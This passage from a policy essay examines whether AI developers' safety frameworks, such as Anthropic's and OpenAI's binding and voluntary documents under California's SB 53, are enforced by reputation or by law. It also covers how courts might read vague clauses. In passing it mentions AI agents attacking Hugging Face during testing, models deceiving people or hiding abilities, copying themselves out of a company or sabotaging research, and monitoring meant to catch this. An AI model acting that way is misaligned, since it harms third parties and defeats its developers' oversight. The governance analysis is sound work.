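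Firms made most of their offers privately to particular workers and dropped those who supplied little effort. In the relationships that lasted, workers supplied high effort from the beginning and firms shared the gains generously. This happened even though everyone knew that the fifteenth round was the last. If all the participants cared only about money, no worker would make an effort in that round, so no worker would have a reason to protect a reputation in the fourteenth, and so on back to the first. *Can Relational Contracts Survive Stochastic Interruptions?* (Linardi and Camerer, 2010) reproduced the basic pattern of behavior with two different groups of participants.

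Workers outnumbered firms in the 2004 experiment, so a worker who lost a job might not find another. Brown, Falk and Fehr (2008), in *Competition and Relational Contracts*, reversed the shortage by putting ten firms and seven workers in each market. Workers could now shirk and easily switch firms. Lasting relationships still formed, though less often. When a firm knew a worker was good, it paid that worker more than other firms would offer. A worker who gave maximum effort could be almost certain of another high-wage offer from the same firm.

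The 2008 experiment involved 255 students in Zurich and included two control versions. In one, participants got new identification numbers every round, so nobody could recognize a former partner, and effort was much lower than in the main version. In the other, the experimenters enforced the promised effort, and long relationships were much rarer. These comparisons are good evidence that people form lasting relationships to enforce promises, and not just out of habit. But in the main version, effort fell sharply as the known end of the experiment approached. A developer might also reduce its effort if it believed that a race was nearly over.

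Firms in the experiments also received an exact report of their partner's effort, which outsiders rarely get from an AI developer. Participants had less at stake too, earning roughly 60 Swiss francs each, while a decision to pause could cost a developer tens of millions of dollars. A developer with more customers than it can serve can easily replace one it loses, like a worker in the 2008 market. Reputation would restrain such a developer only if its existing customers gave it better terms than new ones would.

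### What a developer's partners can see and withdraw

A developer makes the promises in its safety framework to everyone at once, and most people cannot see how carefully it tests its models. The economist Jonathan Levin showed in 2003 that when only one side can judge the work, the best available arrangement may be to end the relationship after a bad result, even though this sometimes punishes a partner who did nothing wrong. Similarly, customers might leave a careful developer after an accident and stay with a careless one that has been lucky.

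Employees see the most, and they can resign, join a rival or report a violation to the Attorney General. But many own shares in the company, which may lose value if the company pauses or if they expose a scandal. Oliver Habryka, a critic of Anthropic, said that senior employees who had vouched for its policy were now worth at least tens of millions of dollars. People in that position may still speak up, but they risk losing much more than an ordinary employee would.

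Customers can cancel a contract quickly, and losing a large one would hurt the developer. But they see only a model's price, speed and mistakes. A catastrophe would mostly harm other people, while a pause to keep a safety promise would deny customers a better product, so some would be more likely to punish a developer for keeping its promise than for breaking it.

Investors are in a similar position. They can demand confidential information before providing more money, and they can refuse to provide it, which is a serious threat to a company that spends heavily before it earns. They lose money if a safety failure leads to lawsuits, but also while a finished model sits unused. They will enforce a promise to pause only if they expect the failure to cost more than the delay.

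A government can demand documents, cancel its own purchases or pass a stricter law. The threat of a stricter law may explain much of the voluntary restraint, since legislators have less reason to act when companies keep their word. But governments change after elections, and different parts of government may want opposite things. California, for example, holds developers to their frameworks, while the Pentagon pressed Anthropic for fewer restrictions.

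The theory of repeated dealing fits rival laboratories best, because each makes its own promises and can punish another's breach by breaking them. If one skips a promised pause, the others can skip theirs. But this punishment makes the public less safe, and rivals can use it only if they know that a breach occurred. They can see when another company releases a model and how the model scores, but usually not what the internal tests found.

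Most of the people a catastrophe would harm have no relationship with the developer that they could end, so they can't take away its staff or revenue. They can still vote for stricter laws.

### Did anyone penalize Anthropic?

Anthropic's removal of its pause commitment in February 2026 is a partial test of how much these relationships restrain a developer. The change drew hostile headlines and strong criticism from people who had followed the company for years. Some refused to trust new promises, as the cheated supplier does in Baker, Gibbons and Murphy's model. Ruben Bloom, who helps run the online forum LessWrong, wrote that Anthropic employees had told him in 2022 that the company was committed to not pushing the frontier of AI. He said that after it abandoned that position, people cited its safety policy as the reason to trust it, and now it had gone back on that policy too. Eliezer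 Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI companies, said he had never believed in the policy, so he had no trust to withdraw.

Anthropic suffered little visible harm. Its critics thought less of the company, but they did not name any customer or investor that had left. The main reported employee departure is still Mrinank Sharma's, and the evidence about why he left is weak. Other staff defended the revision. Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher, said the company had misjudged what the political environment would be like, and that the new commitments still had "some heft". Some critics credited the company for its candour and for standing up to the Pentagon at around the same time.

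Reputation may have made Anthropic more honest about changing its policy, but it did not preserve the commitment. The old promise had never required a long and expensive pause, and the company withdrew it before it could require one. Losing its special standing probably did Anthropic little harm, because it was still trusted about as much as its rivals, none of which had made a much firmer promise. A defender of informal enforcement could still argue that it worked here. Relational contracts are supposed to adapt to new information, and Anthropic changed its policy openly instead of breaking it in secret, which suggests that it feared being caught in a breach.

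Disagreement about how firmly the old policy had bound Anthropic also reduced the penalty. Baker and colleagues note that the parties to an informal agreement often need to understand it clearly, though people sometimes assume such agreements are vague. Two firms that have traded for years can leave a phrase vague on paper because both know what it means. A framework has thousands of readers, most of whom have never met the people who wrote it and must rely mainly on the text. If half of them think the company broke its word and half think it used a right it had always had, only the first half has a reason to penalize it. Vague wording therefore weakens enforcement by reputation as well as by courts, which is a serious problem for the view that wording is secondary.

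### How an adherence duty affects informal enforcement

The law can make reputation more effective by helping outsiders learn about breaches, as SB 53 does through its disclosure duties and its protection for some employees who report violations. Suppose again that trust is worth 1 a year, the discount factor is 0.9 and the developer would gain 5 by breaking its promise. If outsiders have a 40% chance of learning about the breach, the developer expects to lose only 3.6, so it breaks the promise. If the law raises that chance to 80%, the expected loss is 7.2, and the developer keeps its promise even without the threat of a fine.

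Law can also weaken informal enforcement by reducing what a party loses when it breaks a promise. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy found in a 1994 article that a good enough formal contract can make a relational one impossible, because a party that breaks its word can fall back on the formal contract. If customers believed that the law kept every developer reasonably safe, many would keep buying from one they no longer trusted. Suppose this raised the developer's fallback from 0 to 0.5 a year. Even if outsiders were certain to learn of a breach, the developer would lose only 4.5, which is less than the 5 it would gain from the breach.

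SB 53 probably supports reputation more than it weakens it. It sets no minimum standard of safety, so customers have little reason to feel protected when a developer breaks a voluntary promise. Strict minimum standards would leave customers better protected after a broken promise, but the public would also depend less on voluntary promises. Formal terms can also help an informal relationship adapt as events unfold. In an essay on their twenty years of joint research, Gibbons, Baker and Murphy mention later work on how contracts between firms might do this.

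Drawing on laboratory exchange games, Gächter argues in *Incentives crowd out voluntary cooperation* that explicit incentives may reduce goodwill directly. At an AI company, staff who used to ask what would make a model safer might start asking lawyers what the framework strictly requires. Triantis describes a related danger in private contracts, where someone who proposes replacing trust with legal terms may seem not to feel bound by trust. A legal duty for developers to follow their own frameworks largely avoids this second problem, because the law applies to every large developer, so no company has to propose it.

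Scott's preference for two systems resembles the current practice of some developers, who publish one document for legal compliance and keep a separate voluntary policy. But in Scott's version, the legal part consists of clear rules. If a developer's compliance document is as vague as its voluntary policy, the developer has the flexibility of informal norms in both, and courts have no clear rules to apply.

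Triantis also cites an argument by Eggleston, Posner and Zeckhauser that a contract has to cover only the situations in which the payoffs are very high, because the threat of retaliation may fail there. A developer has little to gain from skipping a routine safety meeting, so the opinion of its staff may be enough to make it hold one. But it may have a great deal to gain from releasing a model that has crossed a capability threshold, especially if a rival is close behind. By this reasoning, the threshold and the promise to pause are the parts of a framework that most need precise wording and court enforcement.

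## Did frameworks become vaguer once they were binding?

If developers write vaguely because they fear liability, their frameworks should have become vaguer around 1 January 2026, when SB 53 took effect. The change should be largest in the clauses that could stop a release. A document that a developer must follow by law should also commit the developer to less than a voluntary one.

If vague wording is efficient, we would expect frameworks to be vague where tests are immature and exact where tests are good, whatever the law requires. We would also expect them to become more exact as testing improves. If informal enforcement matters more than wording, a developer might remove a promise from its framework but still honor it because its staff and customers expect it to.

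### Twelve frameworks written before the duty

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from the nonprofit SaferAI, is the most detailed comparison. It scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups, which cover how a company identifies risks, analyses them, reduces them and organizes its decisions. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%.

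Most of the frameworks used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps such as pausing development. All twelve companies scored below 25% on stating, in terms outsiders could check, how much risk they would accept, and they typically relied on words like "severe" and "acceptable".

Some of the results fit the efficiency view. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve would score 74% for information security but only 40% for safeguards against misuse. Security teams can borrow established methods from other industries, while developers are still working out how to stop people misusing a model. The median score for measures against losing control of a model was 6%, and nobody yet knows which measures would work.

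Corporate governance is harder to explain this way, because appointing an executive or an auditor takes no new science. The best practices combined would score 75%, but the median was 20%. Eight companies scored zero for having an executive responsible for risk, and seven scored zero for internal audit.

Ten of the twelve did score at least 50% for describing how they decide whether to develop or release a model. Developers therefore explain their decision procedures much more fully than the amount of risk that would make them stop. The efficiency view would predict this, because a promise to hold a review is easier to write than a limit on risk. Such a promise is also easier to keep, which would appeal to a developer worried about liability.

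The frameworks' dates show that SB 53's adherence duty was not the only cause of vague wording. For Anthropic, Stelling and colleagues scored version 2.2 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025. OpenAI's then-current Preparedness Framework dated from April, xAI's framework from August, and Google DeepMind's from 22 September, a week before Governor Newsom signed the act. "May consider" was therefore common before any state required a developer to follow its own framework. However, developers could anticipate the law, and they already faced lawsuits under consumer-protection and securities law. The study weakens the claim that SB 53 made frameworks vague, but it does not rule out liability in general as a cause.

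Its scores are also an imperfect measure of vagueness. Frameworks lost marks for discretionary wording, but also for leaving topics out, so a score of 18% does not mean that 82% of the wording was vague. Stelling and colleagues caution that they assessed documents, not conduct. A careful company would score badly if its framework was short, and a company could score well for a badly designed process. Several researchers reviewed the scores, but deciding whether a framework addressed a criterion "partially" or "moderately" still required judgement. SaferAI had also helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework, which came third with 24%.

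SaferAI gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 21%, whereas AI Lab Watch gave them 20% and 5%. AI Lab Watch considered more than the frameworks, and Meta's framework was more explicit than Google's about risk scenarios and monitoring after release. A company's rank in SaferAI's study is therefore weak evidence of how safe it is. The study is more useful for showing which subjects developers avoid making commitments about.

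### What Google and xAI changed in 2025

Google DeepMind and xAI revised their frameworks while SaferAI was assessing them. Stelling and colleagues compared the versions and found several promises that had become looser:

| Developer and subject | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Google, AI research threshold | "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates" | "substantially accelerating from historical rates" |
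| Google, the written argument that a model is safe | "will be updated" | "may be updated if deemed necessary" |
| Google, oversight | Names three internal councils | "appropriate governance function" |
| xAI, warning law enforcement | Will notify "immediately" | "may notify" |
| xAI, outside testing of safeguards | Commits to it | No commitment |

Google may have had a scientific reason to drop "2x", perhaps because it decided that the number measured the wrong thing. Anthropic also found it hard to define a threshold for faster AI research. But Google also merged two cyber thresholds that had numerical benchmarks into one definition. Cyber tests are among the better ones, so if the efficiency view were right, we would expect more exact wording there, unless models had already become too capable for those benchmarks to be useful.

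The work of revising a framework might explain the removal of the councils' names, but it cannot explain the change from "will" to "may". A company that names its councils has to revise its framework whenever it reorganizes, and SB 53 was about to require developers to publish and justify material changes. Removing the names for this reason would still be a response to the law, but the public loses much less from it than from a weaker promise to act.

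xAI's February 2025 draft contained specific capability thresholds, which it removed from the August version. In July it had released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's cyber thresholds. A developer that wanted to avoid its own limits would make this change at this time. xAI could reply that it had never adopted the draft, which Gallagher describes as consisting largely of placeholders. The August version also contained the numerical limit on dishonesty, so xAI did not become vaguer throughout.

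Neither company clearly justified the changes that Stelling and colleagues list. A company may make the same changes because it has learned something new or because it finds its promises inconvenient, and outsiders cannot tell which without a published reason.

OpenAI's revision of April 2025, five months before SB 53 became law, also had mixed effects. It cut the framework's four danger levels to two, High and Critical. According to the blog post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, one could argue that the lower levels did nothing, since every decent model would reach Medium and everyone had agreed that OpenAI could release Medium models. The change gave readers a coarser scale but did not loosen the condition for releasing a model.

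The revision also dropped an earlier version's programme for finding new kinds of risk. But OpenAI added "Safeguards Reports", internal documents that explain how it will design strong protections and check that they work, according to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. A count of vague words before and after the revision would not show most of these changes.

### Anthropic's two documents

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before the adherence duty began. Anthropic said this would be its framework under SB 53 and other regulation. It said the *Responsible Scaling Policy* would remain voluntary and describe what the company believed best practice should be, "even when that goes beyond or otherwise differs from current regulatory requirements".

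Both documents sort models into levels by their dangerous abilities. The compliance framework covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; sabotage by AI; and loss of control. The voluntary policy's formal thresholds at the time covered weapons and AI research, so the binding document addressed more kinds of risk.

The documents differ more in their safeguards. Under the voluntary policy, a model that reached the ASL-3 threshold had to have ASL-3 protections. According to Gallagher, the compliance framework defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. Anthropic says the framework explains its "approach to mitigations". This closely matches SB 53, which requires a developer only to describe how it approaches each topic.

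At the end of 2025, the voluntary policy also still included its commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. If Gallagher is right about the compliance framework, nothing in it would trigger a similar pause, because it makes no safeguard compulsory at any level.

Gallagher, writing about The Midas Project's findings, calls the binding text "significantly thinner" and says Anthropic designed it to be easy to pass. The difference in content is good evidence that Anthropic kept its strongest promises out of the document that the law enforces. Her claim about its purpose is less certain, because Anthropic may have wanted to experiment with its voluntary policy without making every experiment a legal duty. In either case, legal liability affected where the company put its firm promises.

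In February 2026 Anthropic removed the pause from its voluntary policy as well. The company's stated reason, that competitors would keep going if it stopped, is a better explanation than SB 53, because Anthropic had already chosen a different document for compliance. Weakening the voluntary policy made the two documents more similar, whereas a comparison made only in December would have suggested that the law was causing them to diverge.

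### OpenAI's two documents

OpenAI and its critics disagreed about the wording of its voluntary framework before it published a separate compliance document. In February 2026, OpenAI classified GPT-5.3-Codex as High for cybersecurity. Critics said the Preparedness Framework therefore required safeguards against misalignment (behaviour the developer did not intend). OpenAI called the wording ambiguous and said those safeguards were meant only for models that could also work independently for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to test. The bloggers Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, whom Gallagher cites, concluded that the wording was not ambiguous.

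In May OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, its document for SB 53. OpenAI said the document applies relevant parts of the Preparedness Framework to specific regulatory obligations. The timing suggests that OpenAI may have wanted a text that critics could less easily use against it, but a company operating in California and Europe would have needed to match its documents to the new laws anyway.

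The most important clauses compare as follows:

| Subject | Preparedness Framework (voluntary) | Frontier Governance Framework (binding) |
|---|---|---|
| Highest cyber threshold | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened systems without help, or carries out novel attacks on hardened targets | Almost identical |
| Release | No release at High until risks are "sufficiently minimized" | No release if risks exceed "acceptable" levels, unless further measures reduce them |
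| Development | Critical models need safeguards during development, even if no release is planned | No separate requirement for models at the highest level |

OpenAI's binding text is no vaguer about the threshold than its voluntary framework, and it adds examples for each level. It also covers harmful manipulation, probably because the EU's Code of Practice does, while the voluntary framework does not track it. The release clauses in the two documents are about equally open to interpretation, since OpenAI decides what "sufficiently" or "acceptable" means in each.

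The binding document differs from the Preparedness Framework mainly in how it treats models still in development. It states that a model whose risks are acceptable "may be approved for continued development and internal use". A court might infer that OpenAI may not continue with other models, but the Preparedness Framework states this much more directly for Critical models. The weaker clause covers dangers that arise before release, such as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during testing.

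OpenAI says it has two documents because the Preparedness Framework uses different definitions of catastrophic risk and applies regardless of how much computing power a model took to train. This reasonably explains why the documents differ in scope, but not why the binding one lacks the clearer rule on development.

In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI makes exact promises mainly where the law already sets numbers. It promises to assess the document at least once every 12 months and publish material changes within 30 days, as SB 53 requires. But it says that it "may solicit" input from outside experts. A developer that copies a statutory deadline takes on almost no new liability, whereas a precise promise about outside testing would create a duty that the statute does not impose.

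Parts of the document describe OpenAI's practices without promising to continue them. For example, OpenAI writes that it "has treated" models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out. Such descriptions can still create legal risk. In the security section, OpenAI writes that "environments are continuously monitored". In August it acknowledged that its model monitoring had not covered every use of tools in training and testing. The Attorney General could compare the two statements under SB 53's ban on misleading claims. OpenAI could answer that the first described network security, not the monitoring of models' behaviour.

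### OpenAI's promised rewrite

On 18 August 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI promised to "evolve" its Preparedness Framework. No replacement appears to have followed by mid-November, so it is not yet known whether the rewrite will be tighter or looser. On 1 September OpenAI was still applying the existing Critical threshold to Astra. Four weeks later, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it wrote that it was "working on a framework" for its new practices. On 5 November it rated GPT-6 Cyber as Critical, up from High for the previous cyber model, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

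OpenAI has meanwhile published much more exact descriptions of its safeguards. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system that aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious behaviour. If staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that an alert of the most serious kind is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company requires this monitoring for all tool-using tests and reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful behaviour) of models at least as capable as Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. It estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used to run the model.

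OpenAI could easily copy these numbers into its binding framework, because it has already designed the system and written the description. The effort of drafting would therefore be a poor explanation for leaving them out. OpenAI might have a good reason to avoid making the numbers permanent, such as expecting a better system soon, but SB 53 would let it amend the framework when that system arrived.

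OpenAI also used open-ended language to describe its new practices. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, it said that it requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage, but that its decisions "may be reviewed" with its Safety Advisory Group, the internal committee that advises on safeguards. It called safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe, an "aspirational north star". The rewrite could turn these practices into firm duties or leave them as aims.

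OpenAI has gone further than its binding text requires. The compliance document says only that OpenAI "may solicit" outside advice, but in November the company signed agreements with four outside evaluators, including METR and Apollo Research, to work inside its laboratories. The evaluators will have access to unreleased models, source code and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. This supports the view that relationships can restrain a company whatever its framework says. But OpenAI was under heavy pressure. California had sued it that week, and OpenAI said the agreements helped it meet a commitment to the White House. The arrangement might not last once that pressure eases, and the binding text would not stop OpenAI from ending it.

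### Evidence from experiments and privacy policies

SB 53 bans false statements about catastrophic risk but leaves developers free to make vague ones. Serra-Garcia, van Damme and Potters (2011) studied a similar choice in *Hiding an Inconvenient Truth*. In their game, two players could each contribute to a shared fund. One player, the leader, knew whether contributions had a low, intermediate or high value. At the intermediate value, both players did better if both contributed, but each could gain by letting the other contribute alone. The leader therefore had a reason to make the other player think the value was high.

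In the experiment, leaders who had to give a precise value often lied by exaggerating it. When they could send a vague message instead, they did so if the value was intermediate but stayed precise if it was high. Their partners could have worked out that a vague message meant an intermediate value, but did not seem to. A ban on lies might likewise push developers towards vague statements, and the public might not treat those statements as bad news. The comparison is limited because the leaders knew the value, whereas a developer may be vague about its model's abilities because it does not know them.

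In *Spin Doctors*, Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann (2021) studied senders who knew a value and could choose how much to reveal about it, but could not lie. Requiring precision improved the flow of information overall and helped naive readers most. Under a similar requirement for safety frameworks, a developer would either report a test score or say nothing about it, so that readers notice the omission. This works only if the developer has a reliable score to report.

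Privacy policies are a closer parallel, because companies write their own and regulators can punish a company that breaks its policy. Reidenberg, Bhatia and colleagues (2016), in *Ambiguity in Privacy Policies and the Impact of Regulation*, scored website policies for vague terms and compared them with notices shaped by government requirements. Notices based on the standard form for American financial firms were less ambiguous than policies that companies had worded freely. So a legal duty does not have to make documents vaguer. Its effect may depend on whether the law also controls their form, as the numerical deadlines in OpenAI's compliance document suggest. But it is much easier for a bank to state whether it shares customer data than for an AI company to state how much risk its model adds.

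### What would separate the explanations

Competition, new science, cautious lawyers and copying could all have made frameworks vaguer without any plan to escape liability. Comparing developers that the adherence duty covers with those it doesn't would remove some of these influences. In an invented example, firm promises fall from 60% to 40% of all promises in the covered group after SB 53 takes effect, and from 60% to 52% in the other group. New science would probably affect both groups, so it could account for the shared fall of 8 points. The covered group's further fall of 12 points might be due to the law.

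They might also be due to competition, because the duty covers the largest developers, which compete most intensely with each other. Stelling and colleagues found that on 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest-scoring framework came from a company outside the five leading developers. They suggest that such companies may find ambitious promises easier to publish because they face less pressure to carry them out. G42, for example, committed to annual outside audits of its compliance. To separate the effect of the duty from that of competition, a study would have to compare companies with similar models and rivals, and few such companies fall outside the duty.

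Changes to individual clauses would be better evidence of the cause. If competition is responsible, promises that delay a release, such as a pause, should weaken, but deadlines for reporting incidents should stay the same. Lawyers worried about liability would loosen both. If new science is responsible, changes should follow published problems with particular tests, and wording should tighten again where tests improve. Google's looser cyber threshold would fit this explanation if Google could show that models had become too capable for the benchmarks it removed.

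If developers copy their wording, the same phrases should appear in the documents of companies with very different models and legal risks. They can easily copy from METR's template, which anyone may use freely and which draws mainly on the EU's Code of Practice and also on SB 53. METR warned that it did not believe the template would reduce risks to acceptable levels. OpenAI's compliance document has some similar headings, such as "risk identification" and "risk tiers", but this does not show that OpenAI copied METR, because both documents follow the EU's Code. A line-by-line comparison of many frameworks could trace phrases like "as appropriate" to a shared source.

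Internal drafts would be the best evidence of motive. They could show whether "will" became "may" after researchers reported a problem with a test, executives discussed a rival, or a lawyer read the text. Developers have little reason to publish such drafts, and lawyers' advice is usually confidential, but a lawsuit could make some of the researchers' and executives' comments public. Records of later decisions would help test the claim that wording is secondary. If a developer stops running outside tests soon after removing its promise to run them, the promise was probably part of the reason it ran them. If the tests continue, the change in wording has done the public little harm so far.

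## Should unclear wording be read against the developer that wrote it?

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026, and within a week The Midas Project accused the company of breaking its own safety framework. The dispute is mainly about what one clause requires. A court that found the clause unclear would have to decide whether OpenAI or the public should bear the consequences of the poor drafting.

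### Two readings of one clause

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires certain safeguards for a model rated High in cybersecurity. Fortune (2026) describes them as safeguards "against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment", meaning wide use of the model inside the company. They are meant to catch a model that deceives people, hides its abilities or otherwise works against its developer's intentions. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High, and according to Gallagher, The Midas Project holds that this should have triggered the safeguards.

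OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, gives a different reading. In a note, OpenAI says it "recently realized" that its framework's wording was "ambiguous" and could suggest that every model rated High for cybersecurity needs the safeguards. It says it meant to require them only when High cyber ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI promised to clarify this in a later version, but none appears to have followed by mid-November.

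OpenAI had a sensible reason to want the narrower duty, but that does not show that it wrote one. Strong hacking skills could help a model copy itself out of the company or sabotage research, but the model would probably also need to work alone for a long time. When OpenAI updated the framework in April 2025, it listed long-range autonomy among the abilities for which it was still developing tests. On OpenAI's reading, a safeguard depended on something the company could not yet measure well. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, who wrote that the text "doesn't look ambiguous to me".

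Even under the narrow reading, the facts can be disputed. OpenAI told Nolan that the model had not demonstrated long-range autonomy on proxy tests, and that its internal experts agreed. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led benchmarks for autonomous work. The system card also contains evidence on both sides. OpenAI said it had no evidence that the model had the autonomy needed for escape or sabotage, but it also described the model's progress through simulated cyberattacks as "suggesting improved long-horizon autonomy". US government testers found that the model was still producing new results after tens of hours.

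OpenAI rated the model High for cybersecurity because it could not rule that level out, but it did not apply the same caution to its uncertainty about autonomy.

If the framework is read to require safeguards for every High cyber model, OpenAI would have had trouble showing that it complied. It was monitoring internal use only after the fact, and it acknowledged that such monitoring could not prevent harm well enough to satisfy a Safeguards Report on internal deployment.

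No official finding on the point appears to have followed. The Attorney General's office would not tell Nolan whether it was investigating. The formal investigation it announced in August concerned the attack on Hugging Face, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), though the office was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law. The caption of the suit it filed in November names other statutes. The disputed safeguards have since become more important. Fortune reported that after the July attack, experts again questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented them.

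### Why an unwelcome default can produce information

Before February, only OpenAI could know which duty it had meant to accept. Contract law has a tool for cases where one side knows more than the other. The law fills gaps in a contract with default terms, which apply unless the parties write something else. Most defaults match what most parties would want, which saves them from having to write it down.

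In *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* (1989), Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner argued that courts should sometimes choose a default that the better-informed party dislikes. To escape this penalty default, that party has to write down the term it prefers, which tells the other side what it knows.

One of their main examples was *Hadley v Baxendale*, an English case from 1854. A mill stood idle because a carrier was late delivering its broken crankshaft for replacement. The court refused to make the carrier pay for the lost profits, because the carrier had not known how much depended on the delivery. This rule gives a mill owner with a lot to lose a reason to say so in advance, and the carrier can then take more care or charge more. If carriers always had to pay for such losses, the owner could keep quiet and pay the ordinary price.

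A similar default could work for safety frameworks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that safeguards cost a developer 8 if every High cyber model needs them and 2 if only autonomous ones do. The developer intends the narrower duty, but stating it would attract criticism that costs another 4, for a total of 6. If a court is equally likely to choose either reading, an unclear clause costs 5 on average, so the developer leaves it unclear. If courts always choose the broader reading, the unclear clause costs 8, so the developer does better by stating the narrower duty. Outsiders then learn what it has promised and can object before the release.

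If the criticism would cost 7 instead, an open statement would cost 9, so the developer would keep the unclear clause and provide the broader safeguards. The public would learn less about the developer's intentions but would get more protection.

Weak enforcement can make the penalty default ineffective. If the state enforces the broader reading in only one case in four, the unclear clause costs the developer an average of 3.5 (0.25 × 8 + 0.75 × 2), and the developer again prefers it to an open statement. A penalty default also cannot make a developer disclose information it doesn't have. A company that doesn't know how much help with a biological weapon is dangerous cannot write down the right number.

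If OpenAI had not noticed the ambiguity, as its account of the February dispute implies, it did not know there was anything to correct. But a company that expects to lose whenever its text is unclear has a strong reason to pay someone to look for unclear clauses. OpenAI also had little legal pressure to fix this one quickly once it had found it.

### Applying contra proferentem to OpenAI's clause

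Under the principle of contra proferentem, courts read unclear wording against the party that wrote it. California's Civil Code applies it to contracts when other rules of interpretation leave the meaning uncertain. Courts often use it against insurers, whose customers usually have to accept a policy as written. A safety framework also has a single author, but it is not a contract, because nobody else agrees to its terms. SB 53 contains no rule for interpreting an unclear framework, so a judge could apply the principle only by analogy.

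The judge would first ask whether the clause has more than one reasonable reading. If Calvin is right that it has only one, OpenAI loses without the judge having to read unclear wording against it. If both readings are reasonable, the judge would look at the rest of the document and the purpose of the safeguards. OpenAI's best argument is about that purpose, since the danger it describes depends partly on autonomy. OpenAI's statement about what it meant should count for much less, because it published that statement with the model, so readers could not have relied on it earlier.

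If the judge still could not choose, contra proferentem would favor the broader reading. OpenAI's note makes this outcome more likely, because OpenAI would struggle to call an impression unreasonable after admitting that its words could create it. OpenAI might therefore win if the judge ruled based on purpose alone, but lose if the judge also applied contra proferentem.

The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear requirements before releasing the model. This is also the strongest reason to read the unclear wording against OpenAI here. Only OpenAI could have removed the doubt, and it could easily have done so by adding one sentence to its framework.

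The principle would also protect SB 53's requirement that developers publish and justify material changes. When a clause is unclear, a developer can switch from a broad reading of its duty to a narrow one and avoid that requirement by calling the switch a clarification. If the clause is read as imposing the broader duty until the developer amends it, the switch counts as a change and the developer has to justify it publicly.

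Contra proferentem would not settle whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy, because that is a question of fact. A legislature could address that question separately by requiring a developer that relies on an exception to prove that the exception applies. The Delaware court put a similar burden on Hexion, which was trying to get out of its merger agreement.

### What "appropriate" could mean by default

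Unlike the clause in OpenAI's framework, "We will apply safeguards as appropriate" does not give a judge two meanings to choose from. A judge cannot adopt the strictest meaning of "appropriate testing", because there is always a stricter one. For example, twelve weeks of testing would be safer than ten, and fifty would be safer still.

"May consider pausing" is not even unclear, and no method of resolving ambiguity can turn "may" into "must".

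A default meaning for "appropriate" has to specify what the developer must do. It could require the strictest practice among comparable developers. Suppose four companies test similar models for 4, 5, 6 and 10 weeks. A fifth, which promised only "appropriate testing", would have to test for 10 weeks unless its framework stated another period. If it thought 6 weeks was enough, it could write "6 weeks" and defend that figure in public. A court could establish the companies' practices from evidence, and at least one company would have shown that the required practice was possible.

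Negligence law offers some support for looking beyond common practice. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held the owner of two tugboats responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs lacked working radios, which would have received weather warnings. Most tug owners had not installed radios either, but Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry could be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. But the radios were also cheap and reliable, and a default based only on the strictest practice would apply even to precautions that were expensive or unreliable.

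One company may test for 10 weeks because its model is unusually dangerous, or because it tests inefficiently. A default could reduce this problem by requiring a practice only after two comparable developers have adopted it, which would set the requirement at 6 weeks in the example. Developers might still avoid exceeding each other's standards, since any improvement could become mandatory for the rest. The state would also need reliable information about what each company does.

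The developer's own past practice would be easier to prove. If it tested its last comparable model for eight weeks, "appropriate" could mean at least eight weeks for the next one. But the developer would then hesitate to try a longer test even once, for fear of it becoming a permanent minimum. A default based on peers' practice would discourage experimentation less, and is probably the better choice if courts also consider cost.

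### Doubts from contract and insurance law

Eric Posner argued in *There Are No Penalty Default Rules in Contract Law* (2006) that contract law does not already work this way and that the usual examples have other explanations. The result in *Hadley*, for instance, may be the term that most customers and carriers would choose, because it keeps ordinary deliveries cheap. Ayres replied the same year in *Ya-Huh* that penalty defaults do exist.

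Their disagreement matters more to a judge than to a legislature. If Posner is right, a judge who wanted to create a penalty default for safety frameworks would have less precedent to rely on. A legislature could create one anyway, because Posner disputes whether contract law contains penalty defaults, not whether an unwelcome default could change how people write.

Insurers' experience gives a more practical reason to doubt that contra proferentem leads to clearer wording. Insurers still often keep ambiguous phrases in their policies, even though courts read them against the insurer. *Contra Proferentem* (Boardman, 2006) explains why. Once courts have decided what an unclear phrase means, the insurer knows how they will treat it, even if it lost the case, and can include the cost of that meaning in its premiums. A clearer replacement might produce new lawsuits with unpredictable results.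 Policyholders, who rarely read court decisions, still cannot tell what the phrase covers.

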